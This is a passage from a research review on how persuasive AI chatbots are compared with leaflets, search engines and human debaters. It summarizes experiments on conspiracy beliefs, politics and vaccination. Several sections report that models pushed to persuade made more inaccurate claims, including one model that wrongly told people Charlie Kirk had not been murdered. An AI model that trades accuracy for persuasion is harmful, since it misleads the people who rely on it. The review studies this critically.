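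The other null results call for caution because the first experiment could not reliably detect a difference smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. Knowing the AI's aim could plausibly have reduced the effect by anywhere from zero to six points. Costello and colleagues estimate that each version except the one without facts had at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half of the standard effect. This summarizes the results better than saying the changes "made no difference".

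The researchers also checked whether their measure of belief had inflated the result. The statement people rated often included their own evidence, so someone might have lowered the rating after giving up one piece of evidence while still believing the theory. This did not explain the result, because belief still fell by 13.3 points when the researchers left the evidence out of the statement. Belief fell by 10.3 points when people rated the statement before elaborating on their reasons.

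Within the conversations, belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on rebuttal with facts or on sources and experts. The use of rapport, stories or appeals to empathy was not linked to how far belief fell. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between versions, because an AI can produce better facts against a theory that is easier to refute. But it is consistent with people's own accounts. When the researchers asked what had persuaded them, those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

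In combined data from three experiments with 2,594 people, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by an extra 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. But the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust, and belief fell by similar amounts in other studies when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

Most people still believed even after the most effective version. Of those who started above the midpoint of the belief scale in the second experiment, 23.1% ended below it after a full conversation, 16.8% after a single message, and 1.5% after discussing something unrelated.

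### More facts, and what they do to accuracy

The largest experiments in this field are about politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports studies run between December 2024 and May 2025 in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the LLM to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

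Each LLM received one of eight prompts at random. LLMs told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for those told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience.

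The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation was .77, but it is uncertain because there were only eight prompts (the interval runs from .09 to .99). The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed other things, and across all their conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

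Post-training also affected how persuasive a model was. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the earlier one moved opinion by 8.6 points and the later one by 11.8, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. The researchers would expect a similar gain from training a model with a hundred times more computing power. In their own post-training, they trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent people that reply. Open models moved opinion by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it. The method made a small open model about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. Training models to copy the most successful conversations had almost no effect on persuasion.

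If each claim added 0.3 points, the brief replies in *Just the Facts*, which made 8.5 fewer claims than the long ones, should have done about 2.6 points worse. They did slightly better instead, and the interval only just rules out a loss that large. The two studies covered different subjects, but it is also a problem to treat 0.3 as the effect of one more fact, because a prompt that asks for evidence changes which facts the LLM chooses and how it argues, as well as how many claims it makes. An LLM told to be brief can drop its weakest points first. Which facts the LLM uses may matter more than how many, but nobody has yet varied the two separately.

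The studies also draw different conclusions about conversation from similar results. Hackenburg's team concluded that talking with an AI is substantially more persuasive than reading a message from it, while *Just the Facts* concluded that a large effect doesn't require a conversation. In the Hackenburg study, a 200-word message moved political opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, and conversation added 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. In *Just the Facts*, the single message had an estimated 79% of the effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Conversation probably helps, though part of the benefit may come from the extra information that fits into nine minutes.

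#### The loss of accuracy

An LLM with web search, whose scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the LLMs' claims in the political conversations as accurate overall. But several of the changes that made the LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

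Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such an AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

The false claims were probably a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Across the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. That test is weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

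A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion. Accuracy seems to fall when someone pushes a model to produce as much supporting evidence as it can. A user can't easily tell when this has happened, because a reply with seven false claims also contains about sixteen true ones.

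### Length, detail and a confident tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the AI's detail and confidence separately. Their 304 American participants judged factual claims and debatable opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The less detailed responses had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, and the more detailed ones had at least two of each. For each level of detail, the researchers had an LLM write a hedged version with phrases like "I'm not sure", a neutral version, and an emphatic version with words like "undoubtedly".

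More detailed messages moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Neutral wording moved them 5.8 points further than hedged wording did, and emphatic wording moved them 3.4 points further than hedged wording. The neutral version also made people more likely to change sides, but the emphatic version did not reliably do so. Perhaps some readers see emphatic wording as overselling. The researchers noticed that the LLM left out words like "might" unless they asked for them, so its default tone was the neutral one, which persuaded people most.

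In the factual task, participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. The AI was always right, although participants didn't know that, so the experiment can't show whether detail is equally persuasive when it supports a wrong answer. The researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual questions right. Since being right meant agreeing with the AI, this removed some of the people who had resisted it, though too few to change the results much.

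Participants misunderstood which side the AI was on almost 10% of the time. They moved away from its actual position in 19% of cases, often because they had misunderstood it. They moved away more often after a hedged answer than after a neutral one. Some apparent resistance to a chatbot may therefore come from misreading its position.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge, from an LLM's explanation alone, how likely its answer was to be correct. In the second of two experiments, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate.

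Many of the questions came from university and professional exams, so most participants couldn't check the answers. In the first experiment, when people read ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the LLMs were right. But Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. It may have been reasonable for people used to better answers to expect more.

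Their result is compatible with the success of the brief replies in *Just the Facts*. Readers who know nothing about a subject may take length as a sign that the writer is knowledgeable, but readers who already have a view can judge whether a reply addresses their reasons for it, and extra words don't help with that. The parent had no view of ear infections before reading the chatbot's several hundred words, so the length could have made its answer more persuasive.

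### Personal details and personal reasons

A chatbot can fit its message to a person in two ways. It can use facts about the person, such as age, education or party, to guess which arguments will appeal, or it can answer the reasons the person has given. With the first method, it might tell a young father about lost working days, while with the second it would answer his stated worry that the infection will spread.

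The best-known evidence for the first method comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 820 American participants debated subjects such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, each arguing a randomly assigned side. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

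When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, they had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than if they had debated another person. If 30% of people would have agreed more after debating a human, odds 81.7% higher would raise that to about 44%. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and reports almost the same increase, 81.2%. It also reports that when one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal information was the more persuasive side 64.4% of the time.

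That figure combines the effect of personal information with the effect of debating an AI. Without the information, GPT-4 had 21.3% higher odds than a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Personalization therefore raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 50%. The *p*-value for that comparison was 0.04, so the true benefit could be close to zero or much larger than 50%. Human debaters did slightly worse when given the same information, though this could also be due to chance.

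Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect from personalization. It added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5, or about 5%, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points. Of the three methods they tried, the simplest gave the LLM the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, but no demographic data. The other two used post-training on data that also included nine demographic and political details. No method added more than a point in any study.

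The 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing someone's reasons beforehand. Everyone in the political experiments had a conversation, where people tend to give their reasons, and even the LLM without advance information could respond to whatever the person typed. The benefit of answering people's own reasons could therefore be much larger than 0.43 points.

In the debates, by contrast, participants argued an assigned side, so what they wrote didn't reveal what they really thought, and the instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. Knowing someone's politics may have been more useful there because GPT-4 had so little else to go on. The two teams also measured outcomes differently, one as odds on a five-point scale and the other as points out of 100. Both sets of results are compatible with a small benefit from personalization, but the political study measured it far more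 precisely, so its estimate is the better guide to ordinary conversations.

Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments were worded very similarly with and without personal information, in features such as pronouns, emotional words and analytical style. This is another reason to doubt that the information had a large effect in the debates. The arguments could still have differed in substance, but the study doesn't show how GPT-4 used the information. The earlier experiments that the paper reviews had mixed results. One found no significant benefit from demographic and political targeting, another found a clear benefit from matching messages to people's psychological profiles, and a third found a slight one.

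*Just the Facts* can't show how much it helps to address a person's own reasons, because even the single message responded to the theory each participant had described. To measure that, researchers would need to give some people a message written for somebody else with the same belief.

### Answers to ordinary questions

In most of these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade, whereas the parent who asked about the earache only wanted to know what to do. The conspiracy conversation worked about as well when the AI had instructions to inform, which suggests that this difference matters less than one might think. Even then, the AI had instructions to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, so it had a side to argue. An ordinary chatbot might mention reasons for waiting as well as reasons for antibiotics.

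In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how LLMs use persuasive techniques when they aren't instructed to persuade. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and had another LLM label the techniques in the replies. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. Among popular human answers to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained at least one technique and 23% contained an appeal to logic.

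Almost any explanation contains an appeal to logic, which makes the near-universal figure less alarming. When the AI was told to persuade, appeals to logic rose to 77%, framing became much more common, and replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. Experiments that tell an AI to persuade therefore exaggerate some habits of ordinary chatbots and reduce others that might protect the user. But the users in this study were also simulated, so Poungpeth and colleagues couldn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

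Most of the experiments also measured belief within minutes of the AI's message. The 2024 conspiracy study and the first of the political studies measured it again weeks later, but neither had an expert contradict the AI in between. Detailed facts might make a message more persuasive at first but also make the false belief easier to correct, because each fact gives the expert something specific to check.

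Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade as well as the AI does if they could supply comparable evidence. A person usually can't do that for every conspiracy theory a stranger might bring up, but a doctor is better able to do it for ear infections because she knows the subject and has just examined the ear. She would still have to ask what the person believes and why, whereas the AI in the experiment received that information before writing its first message.

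## Chatbots compared with pamphlets, fact sheets and search results

The experiments in the last section mostly compared a chatbot with another version of itself or with no message. But a parent worried about an earache at night could also read a hospital leaflet or use a search engine. If a leaflet with the same advice would have convinced the parent just as well, the chatbot has no special persuasive effect to explain.

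### A government leaflet against two chatbots

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each had a child aged about 11 to 17 who had not had the vaccine, as far as the parent knew. About a week after a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned parents to read nothing, to read their own government's material on HPV, or to talk with one of two chatbots. The parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. Their average rating had started at 27.

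The researchers tried to make the comparison fair to the leaflet. It had 589 to 680 words, depending on the country, and parents had to spend at least three minutes on it, the same minimum as for the chatbots. Both chatbots used GPT-4o, had instructions to encourage vaccination, and received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One replied in the model's usual style and averaged 821 words per conversation. The other had to sound conversational and use at most three sentences per message, and it averaged 373 words.

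| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

The figures are points gained relative to parents who read nothing, with 95% intervals. The immediate effects were *d* = 0.53 for the leaflet, 0.48 for the chatbot in its usual style and 0.33 for the chatbot with short replies. The leaflet clearly beat the short-reply chatbot, by about five points, but its lead over the usual-style chatbot was small enough to be chance.

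After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a statistically significant effect, but the chatbot in its usual style narrowly missed significance (*p* = .053). When Sehgal and colleagues compared the leaflet with the chatbots directly, its leads of 2.2 and 2.9 points could both have been due to chance. The trial also had only about 324 parents per group instead of the planned 431. It therefore provides no evidence that a chatbot outperforms a good leaflet, and only weak evidence that a leaflet's effect lasts longer. Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots measurably increased the number of children vaccinated by day 45.

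More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups than the other groups. About 81% of parents in the chatbot groups gave a rating straight afterwards, compared with 87% of the leaflet group and 90% of those who read nothing. The main reason was that 72 parents in the chatbot groups opened the survey but didn't finish the conversation and the question after it, compared with nine dropouts at that stage in the leaflet group. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. The researchers estimated the missing ratings from what else they knew about each parent, but this can't show whether people quit because the chatbot annoyed them. If they did, the trial overstates how well the chatbots did compared with the leaflet.

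Parents found the chatbot in its usual style more empathetic than the leaflet and spent 69 seconds longer with it, but with no visible benefit. Within the conversations, appeals to evidence and trusted experts were associated with higher intentions to vaccinate, while listening and personal empathy were associated with lower intentions. This doesn't show that empathy does harm, because reluctant parents may have prompted more listening.

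Sehgal and colleagues also describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a brochure on the same vaccine. The researchers measured parents' intentions only in the same session, and parents spent much more time with the chatbot than with the brochure. Holding someone's attention for longer is a real advantage, but a longer leaflet might have it too.

### A fact list against a conversation

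Two experiments on conspiracy theories found the opposite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covers 472 people who held a conspiratorial view of the Trump shooting and 1,042 who held one of the Kirk shooting. As in the earlier conspiracy experiments, participants rated an LLM's summary of their own theory from 0 to 100.

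Half of them then talked with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the shooting, citing news organisations such as the Associated Press and Fox News. The rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list after the Trump shooting (interval 1.5 to 9.7; *d* = 0.32) and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk shooting (3.4 to 9.5; *d* = 0.35). Its advantage over the debate about pets was only slightly larger, at 7.0 and 7.5 points, so the list lowered belief by only about a point.

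The conversation's advantage over the list depended on the measure. It was clearest for the theory people had stated in their own words, which was the one the LLM had argued against. In the Kirk experiment, belief in "a cover-up or conspiracy" fell by 5.9 points more after the conversation than after the list. In the Trump experiment, the difference was 3.2 points and just missed significance. Trust in the official explanation was no higher after the conversation than after the list in either experiment.

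People dropped out of the conversation here too. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during or after it, while nobody left the group given the list. Costello and colleagues cautiously counted dropouts as unchanged. They also tested the results under the worst assumptions about who had left. The Kirk results held up, but the Trump experiment was too small to show that the conversation would still beat the list. In 34 conversations about Kirk, the LLM wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, a mistake that a fact-checked list would not contain.

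### Why the leaflet worked and the fact list didn't

The chatbots did well in both studies, adding about 8 to 12 points to parents' intentions and taking about 7 points off conspiracy beliefs. The effect of the written text differed far more between the studies, at 13.5 points for parents and about one point for conspiracy believers. The question is mostly why one text worked so much better than the other.

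A likely reason is that parents' doubts about a vaccine are predictable. Parents in the HPV trial rated the importance of reasons for not vaccinating out of 100. Side effects averaged 70, and the child not being sexually active averaged 65. Canada's leaflet answered both concerns by saying that the vaccine is safe and works best before a child has any exposure to the virus. Health agencies have had years to learn what parents worry about. By contrast, the theories about Kirk's death ranged from a police cover-up to an Israeli plot. No list of 15 facts could answer them all, but the LLM was given each person's theory and evidence.

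There were also few facts to put in the list. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and a reader who suspects a plot can take a short list of facts as further evidence that someone is hiding the rest. In that experiment, the LLM relied less on facts and more on asking questions than it had with older conspiracy theories, and it more often pointed out that missing information is not evidence of a plot. A list could make that point too, but this one mainly gave facts.

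People's prior beliefs probably mattered too. Many of the parents wanted to know more, and "needing more information" got an average importance of 59 out of 100. The conspiracy believers already had an explanation and reasons for it, so they were probably harder to persuade with a general text.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Parents rated their intentions, which a clear official recommendation may be enough to change even if it doesn't address all their doubts. Conspiracy believers rated whether a specific statement was true. Their conversations ran for at least five exchanges and averaged nearly seven minutes, probably longer than most people would spend on 15 facts.

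Neither study varied these things separately, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The factor most likely to matter is whether the text addressed the reader's own reasons. The leaflet couldn't respond to parents, yet it did at least as well as chatbots with access to each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, while a fact list that wasn't written for anyone's particular theory had very little effect. This suggests that being able to reply matters less than addressing the right objection. Most parents worry about the same few things when a child has an earache, so a well-written leaflet could probably address those worries nearly as well as a chatbot.

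### What a results page shows

Search engines leave more of the work to the user than chatbots do. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) list three advantages of a conventional results page: it links directly to sources, shows whether they agree, and gives clues to their reliability, such as the publisher's name. But users have to open several pages, find the relevant passage in each and combine the information themselves, and search engines handle long, complicated questions badly.

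If the parent had searched for earache and antibiotics, the results page might have listed a health service that recommends waiting, a private clinic that offers same-day prescriptions and a forum where parents disagree. The parent would have seen at once that the sources disagreed, and might have wondered what the clinic stood to gain. A chatbot could draw on all three pages and still give a single answer. It could also describe the disagreement, but the parent would depend on it to do so.

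The questions people ask matter too. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, using either a search engine or an LLM. Both drew on the same 47 documents, split roughly evenly for and against. Those using the LLM asked more one-sided questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, an LLM that shared the user's opinion made their questions even more one-sided. The search engine returned articles regardless of their stance, so even someone who typed a loaded query could see the other side's headlines.

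### Right on average, and wrong together

It is less clear whether any of this affects what people believe. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political issues with a search engine or one of three chatbots. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 before and after. Research made them believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount whether they used a search engine or a chatbot. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

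The two tools may differ more than this suggests. In the team's statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to ignore differences smaller than 0.05, but the interval extends well past that in both directions. Chatbots could have been worse than search engines by about a third of the benefit of doing research, or better by half of it.

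In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. LLMs told to persuade did move opinions by several points in the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, but those experiments measured agreement with a political position, while the team's measured belief in factual statements. A chatbot can argue hard for a policy without misstating the facts.

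Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result in two nationally representative experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help and were confident in what they had learned, but their learning and confidence did not differ substantially from those of people who used Google.

Averages like these can hide what happens when the chatbot is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether tricky claims were true. One group had no help, one read ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system, and one read an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those same paragraphs. Two more groups saw other combinations.

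| Share of claims judged correctly | No help | Wikipedia paragraphs | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations were as good as the paragraphs and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had read nothing. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests that they didn't notice a difference. Some said the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, and others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

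Each group had only 16 people, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old. It was right about 78% of the time. If a newer model were right 95% of the time, and readers reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in this study, readers of its explanations would judge about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 78% for readers of the paragraphs. They would be more accurate overall but still less accurate when the model was wrong, which is the only situation a doctor faces when correcting a chatbot's advice.

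Spatharioti and colleagues saw the same pattern in a task that matters more than trivia to people who need a car. Ninety Americans compared pairs of sport utility vehicles to find the one with more cargo space for its length. Those with an LLM worked faster than those with a search engine, and chose about as accurately when the LLM was right. The last pair included a Toyota whose cargo space the LLM tended to get wrong, because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. Many users relied on the wrong number, although they could have found the correct one on a manufacturer's page.

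### AI summaries above the links

The difference between chatbots and search engines is shrinking, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary on the results page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. The pages had a summary stressing benefits, a summary stressing harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they argued (*d* of about 0.25 for each), even though ordinary results were on the same page.

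Summaries about harms also reduced people's intentions to act and their support for related policies. Summaries about benefits had no detectable effect on either, although the difference between the two kinds could have been due to chance. Summaries about harms changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. People who knew less about an issue were more open to summaries about its benefits, as a parent who has never thought about ear infections might be.

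The links only help if people use them. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also gives the figure of 15%, and found that people very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary. These data are observational, so the summaries may not have caused the difference. Google may show them mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. But even without a summary, most visits ended without a click on a result, so the typical searcher does not carefully compare several sources.

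Citations can also reassure people who never check them. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results made people trust the results more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

### Knowing less about the answer

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, looked at how well people understood what they had found. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, most people researched a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that ChatGPT users felt they had learned less, put less effort into their advice, and wrote shorter,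 more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and were less inclined to follow it.

In a second experiment, researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary, to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given people less varied information. The difference remained, as it did when both groups used Google and one read its AI summary instead of the links. In another experiment, the researchers added live web links to an LLM's answers, but people who had already read the answer saw little reason to open them.

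Advice to a friend is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone may write less because a summary seems to have covered everything. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, also points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. The results are compatible with the British study, because a person can correctly judge a statement to be true without being able to say much about it.

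### Nobody corrected the readers

A larger initial effect doesn't mean that a belief is harder to correct, as in the invented case of the chatbot and the leaflet. None of these trials measured resistance to correction. The HPV researchers followed parents for 45 days but didn't contradict what they had read, so they measured only how much the effects faded. At the end, about 44% of the leaflet's effect remained, compared with 31% for the chatbot in its usual style, but this difference could be due to chance. Both gave parents sound advice, and a false belief might fade differently.

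The conspiracy experiments included follow-ups one to two months later, but these covered other events and theories. The main analyses also combined the people who had read the list with those who had talked about pets, so they can't show whether the conversation's effect outlasted the list's. Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing a correction. After the search, they showed people a new article opposing their original view, but they had already measured people's attitudes for the last time.

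The search experiments suggest two opposite predictions about whether people who use a chatbot are harder to correct than people who search. People who get their answer from a chatbot do less of the work themselves, and the firefighter experiments found that beliefs survived better when people had written their own explanation. A parent who spent an hour comparing websites and concluded that the girl needed antibiotics might therefore be harder to correct than one who read the same conclusion in a chatbot's reply. But the parent who searched would probably have come across the case for waiting, and could recognise it when the doctor made it. The chatbot's reader might be harder to correct because they might be hearing that case for the first time, in two minutes, with nothing to compare it with.

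## Chatbots compared with human experts and advisers

A doctor can answer a parent's objections, which a leaflet can't, and she has training and professional standing that a chatbot lacks. Most of the evidence on whether these advantages make her more persuasive comes from studies of champion debaters, ordinary people giving advice, and AI-written text labeled as an expert's, rather than studies of doctors.

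### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for people who were more persuasive than an AI. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AIs ranged from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 from early 2026, and were instructed to use information in their arguments.

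The table gives each group's effect in points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour plus bonuses, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour plus prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
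| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour plus bonuses, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | The same pay, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice, and practised on about five real participants. The best of them could win £1,000, and they earned an average bonus of about £8.50 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. Across three experiments combined, the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did (interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the first experiment alone, the difference was 6.0 points.

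No human persuader did better than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

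Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed the canvassers at fundraising, their own job, in the fourth experiment. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for talking with Claude.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

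### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. To test whether these differences explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues tried improving the debaters' performance and handicapping the AI.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance.

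Limiting the AI worked much better. The researchers kept its messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it did 4.2 points worse than the same AIs without limits. This is strong evidence that the AI won by writing more in the time available. The result doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the limits changed both.

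The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker but felt only 7 points less understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation across a small number of groups, but it fits the earlier political experiments, in which LLMs that made more claims were more persuasive.

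It fits less well with *Just the Facts*, where brief replies were at least as persuasive as long ones. But even the brief AI in that paper made nearly 18 claims per conversation, about 50% more than the handicapped AI, so cutting evidence may reduce persuasion only below a certain number of claims.

False evidence could also persuade people. The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed unable to tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had made things up.

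### How far a debater resembles a doctor

Typing limited the debaters to about 34 words a minute, whereas a doctor mostly speaks, at about 150. A doctor could read one of the AI's replies aloud in two minutes. But the AI wrote six or seven replies per conversation, around 1,900 words in all, and reading them aloud would take nearly 13 minutes, about as long as an average visit to a general practitioner.

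The doctor may not need that many words. The coached debaters wrote only about 280 words per conversation, roughly as many as the doctor says in her two minutes about the earache, and still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. But they spread those words over several replies, each responding to what the other person had just written, while the doctor gave her advice all at once.

The experiment also took away an expert's main advantages. Participants didn't know they were talking to a champion debater, so the debaters' reputations couldn't help. The debaters were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as doctors who message their patients. Nor did the debaters have private evidence of the kind the doctor got by looking at the girl's eardrum, since anyone can look up facts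 about a policy.

People can disagree about a policy because they want different things, whereas the parent and the doctor both want the girl to get better. That should make the doctor's job easier than a debater's. But the doctor also has to undo what an AI has already said, which is harder and which no one in these experiments had to do.

### Advice that people liked but did not act on

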